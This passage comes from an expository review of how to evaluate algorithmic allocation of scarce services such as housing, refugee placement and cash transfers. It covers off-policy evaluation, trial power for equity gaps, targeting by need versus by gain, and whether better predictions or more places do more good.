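Zezulka and Genin call these percentages re-employment probabilities, but they fall as the programmes grow, so they appear to be rates of long-term unemployment. The fairness rule matters more in larger programmes, because the extra places would nearly close the gap if the rule didn't keep most of it open. An agency that checked only its predictions would consider the constrained policy fairer, although women end up worse off under it. The other fairness rules for predictions that Zezulka and Genin tested also widened the gap.

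### What these cases have that housing lacks

Refugee placement satisfies positivity better than housing does, because a refugee without family ties could have gone to almost any location, whereas people with low VI-SPDAT scores rarely entered supportive housing. But the refugee data are sparse for small locations. Some American locations received only one or two of the 919 people in the test group, and a separate model for a small location has few past arrivals to learn from.

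The outcome data are also more complete. American agencies must report whether each refugee has a job after 90 days, and the Swiss authorities track employment for several years, whereas in a homeless-services database someone can be recorded as a success because they stopped asking for help. Ninety days is short, but early employment predicts later employment. In the Swiss data, people who had a job at the end of their first calendar year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of their third.

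A trial is also easier to justify for refugee matching than for housing allocation. Everyone in a refugee-matching trial gets a place to live, and the comparison group gets the placement it would have had anyway. In a housing trial, the new rule would cause some people to get a home and others to miss out.

Random assignment in the past does not solve the problem of interference. If an algorithm sends many refugees with the same background to one town, they may compete for the same jobs or help each other find work. Records from a period when officials scattered such refugees across the country can't show which effect would be larger.

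## How can a claimed equity gain be verified?

The equity gains in the housing studies are for allocations that nobody has carried out, so the strength of the evidence depends on where the outcomes came from. The weakest method uses a model to generate the outcomes people would have had under the new policy. A better one uses the real outcomes of people whose records were not used to design the policy. The strongest evidence comes from running the policy in an experiment, but an experiment can still miss errors that matter for equity. It also needs many more people to detect a change in the gap between two groups than to detect an overall gain.

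### Outcomes generated by a model

The St. Louis and Los Angeles researchers scored their policies with outcomes generated by a model. Tang and colleagues tested theirs on later applicants, but a model had to estimate the outcome of anyone whom the policy would have placed differently. They chose that model for its fit to the entire dataset, including the earlier years they had used to build the policy. A chance pattern in those years can therefore affect both the policy and its evaluation. If employed people with rent subsidies happened to do well in 2016, the policy may favour such people and may also score higher for doing so.

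Tang and colleagues checked this model's calibration using propensity weights, which made the people who had received each programme resemble all applicants in their recorded characteristics. They also compared calibration between racial groups, because overestimating one group's success in a programme would make that group's results look better than they were. These checks can show whether the model fits one group badly, but they don't detect hidden confounding.

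In the earlier example of the unrecorded relatives, the programme raised everyone's chances by 10 percentage points. The success rates with and without it were 72% and 38% in group A, where caseworkers favoured people with a relative, and 60% and 50% in group B. A model that predicts exactly these four percentages is perfectly calibrated in both groups, with and without the programme. Propensity weights change nothing, because everyone in a group has the same record and therefore the same weight.

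Yet the model overstates the programme's effect in group A by 24 points. Suppose a new policy gives places to an additional one in eight members of group A. The model would predict a rise of 4.25 points in the group's success rate, but the true rise would be 1.25 points. This 3-point error is about as large as the whole estimated gain in Los Angeles.

### Off-policy evaluation on held-out people

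Off-policy evaluation estimates from old records how a new allocation policy would have performed. It is more convincing when it uses the real outcomes of people whose records the analyst held out before fitting any model or choosing a policy. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, for example, used 40% of its jobseekers to estimate effects, another 40% to learn the policy and the remaining 12,853 to evaluate it.

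As in the refugee studies, the analyst can weight the outcomes of people who happened to receive what the new policy would have given them, or use those people to correct a model's predictions in a doubly robust estimate. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, apply the doubly robust version separately to each group. For a policy π that assigns each person one programme, the estimated average outcome in group g is

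V_g(π) = (1/n_g) Σᵢ { m_π(xᵢ) + Mᵢ × [Yᵢ − m_π(xᵢ)] / e_π(xᵢ) },

where the sum runs over the n_g held-out people in the group. For person i, m_π(xᵢ) is the predicted outcome under the programme that the policy would assign, and e_π(xᵢ) is the chance that the person had of getting that programme in the past. Yᵢ is the actual outcome, and Mᵢ is 1 if the person really received that programme and 0 if not. The change in the gap between groups g and h is then

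[V_g(new) − V_h(new)] − [V_g(old) − V_h(old)].

If the old policy is actual practice, its two values are simply the groups' average outcomes.

The correction may come from very few people. Among 2,000 held-out people in a group, the policy might give supportive housing to 100. If people like them had a 5% chance of getting it in the past, only about five of the 100 would have received it, and each would carry a weight of 20. For the other 95, the estimate uses only the model's prediction.

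The *effective sample size* measures how much information the weighted records hold. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If ten people have a weight of 2 and one has a weight of 20, it is 40²/440, or about 3.6, so these 11 records hold less information than four equally weighted ones.

Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested such estimates for rules that serve a fixed share of applicants. Li simulated past decisions to vary how far the new rule departed from them. In the setting where past decisions followed a score most strictly, the results depended heavily on which score it was. When it was the new rule's own score, the median effective sample size was 56% of the records, and estimates that used weighting alone were off by more than 10% in 8% of tests. When the score was unrelated to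 the new rule, the median effective sample size was 19%, and the estimates were off by more than 10% in 32% of tests.

A policy that corrects a disparity may depart furthest from past practice in the group it is meant to help, and estimates for that group will then have the least support in the data. An effective sample size calculated for the whole population can hide this problem.

The failure rates above come from tests that used the true propensity scores. When Li estimated the scores, as an agency would have to, weighting alone failed in 37% to 63% of tests instead of 6%. Li describes this as a hard case, since a simpler past allocation rule would be easier to estimate. The doubly robust estimates hardly changed. The effective sample size was also misleading when a crude propensity model gave everyone the same score, because the largest errors then occurred where it was highest.

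Testing on held-out people does not solve the problem of the unrecorded relatives. They had the same caseworkers as everyone else, so their records would show the same 72% and 38%, and the estimate would be wrong by the same amount.

### Bounds on what hidden confounding can conceal

Hidden confounding can make an unfair allocation look fair, or a fair one look unfair. For example, two groups may receive places at equal rates even though one has greater needs that the records miss. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, ask whether people who would fare badly without treatment receive it at equal rates in each group. They use data from before the treatment was available, when all outcomes occurred without it.

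Suppose such data show that 90 of every 100 people in a group would fare badly without help, and that the agency now serves 50 of every 100. At most 10 of those 50 would have been fine without help, so the agency is helping 40 to 50 of the 90 people in need, or 44% to 56%. This range holds however the agency chose whom to serve, provided the underlying risk has not changed.

Scarcity makes the range less useful. If 50 of 100 people would stay homeless without help and only 10 get a place, the share of people in need who receive one could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Two groups could both fall in that range and have very different access. Recorded characteristics can narrow the range, as can an assumption about the strength of hidden confounding. Byun and colleagues found a racial inequity in data on Paxlovid, a drug for Covid-19, that hidden factors as strong as important recorded ones could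 not explain. Their method assesses who receives help but does not measure how much recipients gain from it.

### How selection creates gains that do not exist

Held-out records are a good defence against *selection optimism*, which arises whenever an analyst ranks people by estimated effect and then reports the average estimate among those at the top. The winner's curse in refugee matching is one example.

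A programme that helps nobody can still appear to produce gains if the analyst measures them with the same estimates used to choose who gets a place. Suppose the estimated effects for 1,000 applicants are only normally distributed noise, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest 100 estimates would average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.18, so the analyst would report about 18 extra good outcomes from 100 places.

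The problem remains when some people really benefit. If true effects varied around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the estimates were as noisy as before, the top tenth would appear to gain 0.20 on average but really gain about 0.04.

Noise can also produce an apparent equity gain. Estimates for a small group are often noisier, unless the model pulls them towards an average. Suppose the useless programme's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 in a large group and 0.15 in a small one, and the agency serves the tenth of each group with the highest estimates. Recipients would appear to gain an average of 0.09 in the large group and 0.26 in the small one. If the small group were disadvantaged, the policy would seem to favour it strongly.

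Cross-fitting the outcome model, so that nobody's prediction depends on their own outcome, is not enough to prevent this. Li found that cross-fitting made the estimates even more optimistic if the same people's outcomes had already shaped the policy. A likely reason is that the doubly robust correction adds each person's lucky outcome back into the estimate. Repeatedly learning the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92% in Li's tests. However, this evaluates policies learned from part of the data, which may differ slightly from the final policy.

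### Testing a ranking on fresh data

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, developed a test of whether a ranking picks out the people who benefit most. The analyst applies the finished ranking to new people and estimates the average effect in the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, using doubly robust scores. The *targeting curve* is

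TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect in everyone.

If the top tenth gain 20 points, the next 40% gain 10 and the rest gain 2, the overall average is 7. The curve is at 13 points for the top tenth, 5 for the top half and zero for everyone. With the useless programme, the curve for new people stays at zero apart from sampling error, and the apparent gain of 0.18 disappears.

The *rank-weighted average treatment effect* reduces the curve to one number,

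RATE = ∫₀¹ α(u) TOC(u) du.

Setting the weight α(u) to 1 gives the area under the curve (AUTOC), which depends heavily on the highest-ranked people. Setting it to u gives the Qini coefficient, which gives more weight to the rest of the ranking. In Yadlowsky and colleagues' simulations, the AUTOC was better at detecting a useful ranking when only a small part of the population benefited, and the Qini coefficient was better when most people did. An agency with places for 10% of its applicants might care most about the height of the curve at 10%.

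To test the ranking, the analyst recalculates the RATE on many random halves of the data and uses the spread of the results as its standard error. A RATE clearly above zero means the ranking does better than chance. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence of this in two trials of blood-pressure treatment, but strong evidence for some campaigns in a large advertising trial. The test works for any ranking, so an agency can use it to compare ranking people by a risk score with ranking them by estimated effects.

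The test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 new people, the top tenth contains only 100. If their scores were as noisy as those in the earlier four-row example, their average would have a margin of error of about ±0.2. With 10,000 new people, the margin would be about ±0.07.

To check an equity claim, the analyst should draw a separate curve for each group. A ranking can work well in a large group and be no better than chance in a small one, and the combined curve would still look good. Any hidden confounding also biases the curves, unless the new data come from an experiment.

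### Trials of allocation policies

A randomized experiment can test a claimed equity gain. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) describes trials in which researchers randomly assign people to arms, each with its own allocation rule and a limited number of places. In a housing trial, half of the applicants and half of the vacancies might go to the new policy, and the rest to current practice. If the gap between Black and White applicants' outcomes is smaller under the new policy by more than chance can explain, the policy has narrowed it. Comparing a city before and after it adopts a tool gives weaker evidence, because rents and funding change too.

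When places are scarce, whether one person gets a place depends on who else is in the arm. People's outcomes are therefore not independent, although standard confidence intervals assume they are. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, prove that valid intervals are possible in large samples. They also propose a more precise comparison for trials in which the control arm receives nothing. It compares the people the rule selected in the treatment arm with those it would have selected in the control arm, rather than comparing everyone in the two arms.

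Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each arm, the rule has 100 places to allocate, and about 60% of people succeed. Comparing the whole arms would estimate the gain per place with a margin of error of about ±43 percentage points, because the 900 people in each arm whom the rule would not serve add only noise. Comparing the 100 people served with the 100 in the other arm who would have been served reduces the margin to about ±14 points. In Boehmer and colleagues' simulations, this kind of comparison usually narrowed confidence intervals by more than half, and by a factor of up to eight when places were very scarce. They then reanalysed an Indian charity's trial of such rules for deciding which pregnant women and new mothers would get a call from a health worker, and the results supported the trial's earlier conclusions.

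A trial can still mislead about equity. Random assignment does not correct for a database that misses more returns to homelessness in one group than in another. One arm may also affect the other's outcomes, for instance if clients under the new policy take flats that the other arm's clients would have rented. And staff may not follow the policy. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got access to a tool that recommended job programmes based on estimated effects. The caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, so such a trial measures the effect of offering advice, which may be very different from the effect of following it.

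Some definitions of fairness depend on facts that no trial can measure. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) defines *responders* as people who would succeed with a programme and fail without it. Nobody can observe who they are. If a perfect trial shows that a programme raises a group's success rate from 50% to 60%, responders could make up 10% of the group with nobody harmed, or 50% with another 40% harmed. A trial can therefore measure whether two groups gain equally on average, but it can often give only a range for how much responders' chances of getting a place differ between the groups.

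### Why equity needs a larger trial

Take a trial with two equal arms in which about 60% of people succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, it needs

N = 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For an overall gain of three percentage points, which is roughly what the Los Angeles study estimated, this comes to about 8,400.

A change in the gap between two groups is harder to detect than an average gain across everyone. If the groups are of equal size, each contains half of the people, so the estimate of each group's gain has twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a change of the same size, and more if one group is smaller than the other.

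| What the trial has to detect | Smaller group's share | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gain of 3 points | – | 8,400 |
| Change of 3 points in the gap | 50% | 33,500 |
| Change of 3 points in the gap | 20% | 52,300 |
| Change of 3 points in the gap | 10% | 93,000 |
| Change of 1.5 points in the gap | 50% | 134,000 |

The Los Angeles data contain 63,764 people assessed over about five years. At that rate, enrolling 33,500 people in a trial would take more than two and a half years, even if every applicant took part. The last outcomes would be known two years after that.

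Boehmer and colleagues' idea could reduce these numbers by leaving out of the trial every applicant to whom both policies would give the same service. If the policies differ for 30% of the applicants in each group, the trial would need roughly 2,500 people to detect the overall gain and 10,000 to detect the change in the gap. This works only if both policies are fixed rules, because researchers cannot calculate what a case conference would have decided about someone it never discussed.

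Casacuberta and Hardt found that rough estimates can be good enough, but their finding concerns only the total benefit, so it does not reduce these numbers. A small trial may be enough to choose an efficient policy but still be much too small to show whom that policy favours.

### Experiments that still serve people in need

Agencies are reluctant to let chance override need, and several designs limit how far it does. These designs randomise access to a programme rather than comparing two complete allocation policies, so they mainly measure the programme's effects. But they also produce records for which researchers know how chance affected who got a place. Off-policy evaluation of a new policy usually lacks such records.

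The simplest method is a lottery among applicants with nearly equal claims. An agency with 100 places might give 60 to the people in greatest need and draw lots for the other 40 among the next 80. Forty of those 80 would miss out however the places were allocated. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, note that Owen and Varian analysed such "tie-breaker" designs in 2020.

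The lottery estimates the programme's average effect on people near the cut-off, but provides no evidence about those in greatest need. It is also slow, because 80 people give a margin of error of about ±21 points, and reducing it to ±5 would take about 1,500. If the need score understates one group's need, as the VI-SPDAT probably does for Black clients, the lottery may also include few people from that group.

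Wilder and Welle extend the lottery to everyone, with better odds for people in greater need. Their method chooses each person's probability of getting a place, p(x), to minimise the average of

1/p(x) + 1/(1 − p(x)),

which determines how imprecise the estimated effect will be. The agency sets the number of places and a minimum for how well the allocation must target need. For a person with a 50% chance of a place, the expression equals 4. It rises to 6.25 at 80%, 11.1 at 90% and 101 at 99%. Near-certainty is therefore very costly for learning, and the agency can make the estimate much more precise by giving up a little of it.

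Wilder and Welle tested the design on records from Allegheny County, using simulated programme effects. The records covered 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance and 76,052 people released from jail. To reach 90% of the best possible targeting of need, the design required about 1.5 to 3 times as many people as an ordinary trial with the same number of places. A regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a strict cut-off without any lottery, required 4 to 10 times as many as the ordinary trial.

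The design identifies the average effect on everyone in the trial, including people far from the cut-off, though evidence about those at the extremes takes longer to gather. The agency can also target the design at one group, such as the people in greatest need. The ethical drawback is that some people miss out while others in less need get places. Wilder and Welle could add a rule that the design must serve Black and White people in need about equally well, with little loss of precision. They attribute the small loss to the similar distribution of risk scores in the two groups, so the loss might be larger elsewhere.

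Many agencies cannot accept or reject each applicant on arrival, because places open one at a time. Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, therefore randomise people into priority queues. Someone with a high risk score is likely to be placed in the top queue but may be placed in a lower one. The agency then serves higher queues first, and each queue in order of arrival, as usual. This preserves more of the priority given to need than a randomised waiting list, which puts all applicants in random order.

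If applicants' arrival times are unrelated to their outcomes, given their recorded characteristics, then chance determines who gets housed among similar people. Researchers can then estimate the average effect of housing directly, provided that every type of applicant had some chance of being housed and some chance of missing out. But more people may apply when times are hard. Places are then scarcer and people do worse for other reasons, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of better times to housing.

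In that case, the queue can serve as an instrument, as a caseworker's leniency can, except that assignment to a queue is truly random. The estimate is less precise and covers only people whose queue determined whether they got a home. Suppose half of the applicants are randomly assigned to a top queue, where 80% get housed, and half to a lower queue, where 20% do. For the same precision, this design needs about 2.8 times as many people as a trial that houses everyone in one half and nobody in the other.

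Comparisons between groups also need care, since the people whose housing depended on their queue may differ from one group to another. The method further assumes that the queue affects outcomes only through whether a person is eventually housed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails if timing matters, and an extra six months on the street could easily do lasting harm. They tested the design on the records of 2,317 people in a county housing programme, with simulated outcomes, and have not reported a field trial.

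### What a report of an equity gain should disclose

A report should name the groups, the fairness measure and the comparison allocation, and make clear whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results. It should also give each group's size and its outcome under both allocations in percentage points. Those figures would have made clear what the youth study's 15% gain for under-17s meant. The most important confidence interval is the one for the change in the gap between groups, because separate intervals for each group's outcome do not show whether that gap has changed.

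If the estimate comes from old records, researchers should state which people they used to estimate effects, which to choose the policy and which to test it. For each group, they should report the effective sample size and the number of people who received what the new policy would have assigned them. They should also calculate how much hidden selection in one group alone would be enough to produce the reported gain, because a sensitivity analysis for the whole population can miss this.

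A report claiming an equity gain should include how the researchers learned of bad outcomes and how many outcomes are missing in each group. It should also include the number of people in each group whose prospects get worse under the policy, because a policy can narrow a gap just by harming the group that was ahead.

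## Is it better to target those who gain most, those in greatest need, or to add places?

Even a well-verified effect estimate does not determine who should get a place. In the example, a housing programme would raise Ruth's chance of stable housing from 20% to 25% and Martin's from 50% to 80%. Martin would gain more from a place, but Ruth is worse off, and many people think the urgency of her need is itself a reason to give her the place.

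The recorded outcome may also understate how much a place would help Ruth. If success means staying housed for two years and she loses the home after one, the outcome is recorded as a failure, even if that year indoors spared her a serious illness. Injustice may lower the estimated gain too. If landlords turn away Black tenants, a rent subsidy will help them less, so an agency that ranks people by estimated gain will give them fewer subsidies.

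Need is also easier to estimate than gains. Sharma and Wilder point out that an agency can often learn to predict need from records made before a programme began, but estimating gains reliably requires a trial or a very good substitute for one.

The objection to ranking by need is that it can give scarce places to people who would benefit little from them. Martin then stays homeless, even though a place would probably have housed him and he too has a claim to help.

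### When the two rankings agree

If a programme prevents a fixed share of bad outcomes, ranking by need and ranking by gain select the same people. A programme that prevented a third of returns to homelessness would cut a 90% risk by 30 percentage points and a 30% risk by 10. If the programme lowers everyone's risk by the same number of points, the agency can put the neediest first without reducing the total benefit. The rankings conflict when people can only use the help if they also have something else, such as good health or a landlord who will accept them, and the worst off are least likely to have it.

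An agency can compromise by giving more weight to gains for the worst off. Martin's gain is six times Ruth's, so Ruth gets the place only if her gain counts more than six times as much as his. If the programme raised her chance by 15 points instead of 5, a weight of just over two would be enough. Under the formula that Körtner and Bach used for jobseekers, Martin gets the place when ε is 1 and Ruth gets it when ε is 2.

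Whether an agency should rank by need alone therefore depends on how strongly it favours the worst off, and on how much more or less they gain from the service than others do. Randomised trials provide the best evidence on these differences in gains.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied one-off cash payments by the charity GiveDirectly in western Kenya. GiveDirectly paid about $1,000, worth 75% of an average household's annual spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The researchers analysed 4,749 eligible households, some in villages that received the money and some in villages that did not.

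Haushofer and colleagues used 16 characteristics, such as household size and ownership of major assets, to predict how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption per person to the half with the largest predicted gains. The two halves overlapped because some households were both very poor and likely to gain a lot. To avoid the winner's curse, they predicted each household's results with models fitted to other households, and measured the effects in each half by comparing actual outcomes in the two kinds of village.

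The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest gains, but the money raised household consumption 64% more in the second group than in the first. The conflict between targeting need and targeting gains was smaller for assets and income. There was no conflict for an index of food security, because both halves gained about equally on it.

The choice of rule would change who got the money. Larger households gained more from it and were also better off per person even without it. Households headed by middle-aged adults were more likely to be among those that gained most, while those headed by young or old people were more likely to be among the poorest. Widows' households and those with few working-age adults tended to gain less. Haushofer and colleagues warn that ranking by gain could therefore deepen existing inequalities, and suggest that such households may need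 longer or different help.

They also calculated how averse to inequality a policymaker would have to be to prefer targeting the poorest half. Under their welfare function, the policymaker would have to value an extra dollar roughly three times as much for someone with $100 less. A policymaker who could choose any set of households would combine the two aims. Even at the strongest aversion to inequality they considered, the best allocation for raising consumption gave 64% of the payments to households outside the poorest half. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that ranking by poverty alone is unattractive in this setting unless the policymaker's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

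All these households were already poor, because the charity excluded the 60% to 65% of households in these villages that did not have thatched roofs. The study supports ranking by gain among people who have passed a test of need, but provides much less evidence about whether to drop the test.

Results can also depend on which outcome is measured. In Kenya, the households that gained most in consumption usually also gained most in income and assets. *Cash versus Kind* (2021), which compares cash with a child nutrition programme in Rwanda, did not find this pattern. It uses causal forests to predict which of the two would suit each household better. Its predictions for different outcomes were largely unrelated, so even fine targeting offered "only modest gains" in overall welfare.

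### Reminders to renew student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used far more data, from two trials at community colleges of the City University of New York with 25,167 students in 2017 and 40,638 in 2018. Randomly chosen students received extra emails and text messages reminding them to renew their federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017, and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

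If the colleges could remind only half of their students, reminding a random half would produce 50% of the benefit of reminding everyone. In the 2017 data, choosing the half with the largest effects estimated by a causal forest produced about 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%). Choosing the students least likely to apply without a reminder, which is the usual way to target need, performed very poorly.

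Athey and colleagues did best with a simpler model, which achieved about 75% of the full benefit. It predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If it multiplied the odds by 1.3, a 10% chance would rise to about 13%, a 50% chance to 57% and a 90% chance to 92%. The colleges would remind students with middling chances first. In this study, the students least likely to apply came last. Many students who had dropped out during the year would also have gone without a reminder, because reminders did less for them.

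This is strong evidence that need can be a poor predictor of gain, because the trials were large and Athey and colleagues tested each rule on students whose outcomes they had not used to build it. But a text message mostly helps people who are already close to acting. Supportive housing is much more intensive, and it may do the most for people whom a reminder could not prompt to act.

### Five trials compared

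Sharma and Wilder compared targeting those who gain most with targeting those in greatest need across five trials. They measured need by a person's predicted outcome without the programme, and estimated gains with doubly robust scores and a random forest. To imitate the bias in ordinary records, they removed the recipients with the highest scores and the non-recipients with the lowest before fitting the models.

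They also calculated how much more weight a person at the 75th percentile of need must get than one at the 25th for ranking by need to do better. The last column gives this weight after they removed 5% of the data.

| Trial | People | Ranking by gain compared with ranking by need, no added bias | Weight at which need does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to very poor families in India | 796 | No clear difference | Equal weights are enough |
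| Job training in the United States | 722 | Higher estimate, but not conclusive | More than 100, if any |
| Smaller school classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | Clearly better | About 12 |
| Liquorice gargle for sore throats after surgery | 236 | No clear difference | Equal weights are enough |
| Acupuncture for headaches | 401 | No clear difference | About 6 |

Ranking by estimated gain was clearly better only in the school trial, which was by far the largest. Ranking by need tended to do better than choosing at random, but none of these differences was conclusive. The weights are unstable. In the job-training trial, no weight up to 100 favoured need when 20% of the data was missing, equal weights were enough at 25%, and no weight was enough at 35%. Such jumps suggest that the weights mostly reflect noise.

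Sharma and Wilder are more optimistic, based on a simulation of what more accurate estimates could achieve. They report that even biased effect estimates would usually do better than ranking by need, and that with 5% of the data removed, no weight up to 100 would change this in any trial.

The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion. It ranks people by doubly robust scores, which include each person's actual outcome, and measures the benefit with scores that include the same outcome. In the earlier four-row example, the programme raised everyone's chance of staying housed by exactly 0.2, but recipients who stayed housed had scores of 1.4. Ranking by score would put those recipients first and show a large gain from targeting, even though no gain was possible.

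The more realistic analysis suggests that bias matters when there is something to learn. In the school trial, the advantage of ranking by gain shrank and eventually disappeared as Sharma and Wilder removed more data.

### Do the most vulnerable homeless people gain most?

Tang and colleagues found that the most vulnerable people in Los Angeles also tended to benefit most from housing. If this is right, the choice between targeting need and targeting benefit matters much less there, because an agency could largely do both at once. But the finding comes from their own model of past placements, and no trial has tested it.

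A modelling error can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of stable housing without help and a 60% chance with it. A model predicts the 60% correctly for both, but puts their chances without help at 40% and 60%. The first person then seems needier and seems to gain 20 percentage points, while the second seems to gain nothing. Errors in a model's prediction without the programme make needier people appear to gain more whenever that prediction is used to measure need and also to calculate the gain.

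Haushofer and colleagues think such errors partly explain their results when they repeated the analysis with ordinary linear regression. The regression selected somewhat poorer households than their preferred method did and predicted gains two and a half times as large, but the actual gains were 20% smaller.

Tang and colleagues could partly avoid this problem by measuring vulnerability with the VI-SPDAT instead of their model's predictions, but that would not remove the effect of any hidden selection by caseworkers.

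### Better predictions or more places?

Every comparison so far assumes a fixed number of places. In 2024, Perdomo asked when an agency would do more good by adding places than by improving its predictions. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo asked the same question in 2025 about programmes that aim to reach the worst off. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends both papers.

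The 2025 model assumes that people's predicted and actual outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. The quality of the predictions is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that they explain. If the agency serves a share α of applicants, V(α, R²) is the share of applicants who are both among the worst off and served. The *prediction-access ratio* is

(increase in V per unit of α) ÷ (increase in V per unit of R²).

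Take 1,000 applicants, of whom the agency wants to reach the 100 worst off, and predictions with an R² of 25%. The model gives these results:

| Places | Worst-off people reached | Extra reached with 10 more places | Extra reached if R² rises to 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 32 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 84 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

When places are very scarce, adding a few reaches far more people in the target group than slightly improving the predictions. With 10 places, about half already go to people in that group, so even perfect predictions could reach only five more. Adding ten places would reach four more with the agency's current predictions. With 500 places, the two improvements have nearly the same effect, because most of the worst off already have a place and the new ones go mainly to other people.

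The ratio has to be compared with costs, since raising R² by a percentage point rarely costs the same as adding 10 places. Suppose 10 more places cost $200,000. For a program that starts with 100 places, improving predictions is better value than adding places if each point of R² costs less than about $55,000. For a program that starts with 10 places, that limit falls to about $6,000.

A large improvement in prediction can still be valuable. With 100 places, doubling R² from 25% to 50% would reach 47 of the worst off instead of 32, about as many as adding 75 places would. Such an improvement may not be possible, because much of what happens to people may not be predictable from any records.

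The model also counts every worst-off person who gets a place as a success, however little the place helps. It compares ways of finding people in need but does not test whether need is the right target.

### Choosing neighbourhoods instead of individuals

An agency can also spend less on prediction by serving whole neighbourhoods or schools. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compared this with individual targeting, using a model that *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) sets out and extends. In the model, help raises everyone's welfare by the same amount up to a ceiling, so people already near the ceiling gain less. Individual targeting finds the people with the lowest welfare, but the agency must pay for data about them. Shirali and colleagues found that individual targeting does better than serving whole neighbourhoods only when inequality between neighbourhoods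 is low and the budget is large.

In a simplified example, a city has 10 neighbourhoods of 100 people, and 300 residents would benefit from a $1,000 service. Eighty of them live in one neighbourhood, 60 in another and 20 in each of the other eight. A system that identified all 300 would cost $50,000.

With a budget of $100,000, the city could help 80 people by serving everyone in the poorest neighbourhood. If it bought the targeting system, it could afford to serve only 50 people. With $200,000, it would help 140 people by serving the two poorest neighbourhoods, or 150 by targeting individuals. If need were spread evenly, with 30 people in need in each neighbourhood, the system would be worth buying even on the smaller budget, because serving one neighbourhood would help only 30.

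Jacobsen and Kohli find that targeting groups becomes more attractive when need is widespread and individual welfare is hard to predict. Group targeting also has an advantage in estimating effects, because rough estimates of group effects can be enough for a nearly optimal allocation, as Casacuberta and Hardt show.

The value of predicting individual risk varies between real programmes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a study finding that Wisconsin's system for identifying pupils at risk of dropping out could achieve much of its value without predicting each pupil's risk. They also cite 2025 work by Mashiat and colleagues on outreach to prevent evictions, in which targeting individuals did substantially better than targeting neighbourhoods. Homeless people may be hard to target by neighbourhood, as many move around or share shelters with people whose needs are very different.

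### Designing the whole programme

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues propose that planners decide what data to collect, how many places to offer and how large the benefit should be as a single choice. They use real data to calculate how much good the best targeting rule would do under each combination, then compare combinations that cost the same.

One of their examples is a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, based on a survey of 4,694 households. A short questionnaire that predicts a household's poverty costs $13, and each transfer is $100. At the start, the programme has questionnaires from 20% of households and pays 5% of them.

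If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, paying one more percentage point of households does much more good than surveying one more point. It also costs nearly eight times as much, so the two achieve about the same for the money spent. The starting mix is therefore about right, and a growing programme should expand surveys and payments together.

The answer changes if the planner cares how poor the recipients are. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use a welfare function in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household with half the consumption. This makes it much more valuable to distinguish the very poor from the merely poor, so the planner should spend much of the initial budget on questionnaires. A stronger concern for the worst off can therefore justify investing in better data even when places are scarce.

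The size of the benefit matters too. When 20% of households fill in questionnaires, a small budget does the most good when spent on larger payments to fewer people, while a large budget does the most good when spent on smaller payments to more people. A homelessness agency faces a similar choice over how long to pay each person's rent.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied which data are worth having to predict which German jobseekers will become long-term unemployed. Nearly all the useful information came from people's past dealings with the employment agency. A simple rule based on that history might be enough, and money for further data could be better spent on serving more people.

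Agencies may also be able to use their existing predictions better. The standard method in cash programmes treats each household's predicted income as exact, so it pays the most to households with the lowest predictions, which are often that low partly because of prediction error. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, adjusts each prediction for its uncertainty before setting the payments. In simulations based on surveys from nine African countries, this reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the standard method, with the same budget and predictions. By Yamin's main measure, it also did more good than keeping the standard method and switching to a more flexible machine-learning model.

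Part of that improvement comes from spreading the money more thinly. The saving for the same average reduction in the poverty gap was much smaller, at 6.7%. An agency could spread rent subsidies this way because their amounts can vary, but it cannot split a supportive housing unit between two people.

### When the number of places is fixed

A homelessness agency is often not free to choose between a better model and more homes, because legislators set its budget, grants may pay only for certain services, and new buildings take years. Such an agency can only decide whether a better allocation is worth its cost, and the prediction-access ratio does not affect that decision.

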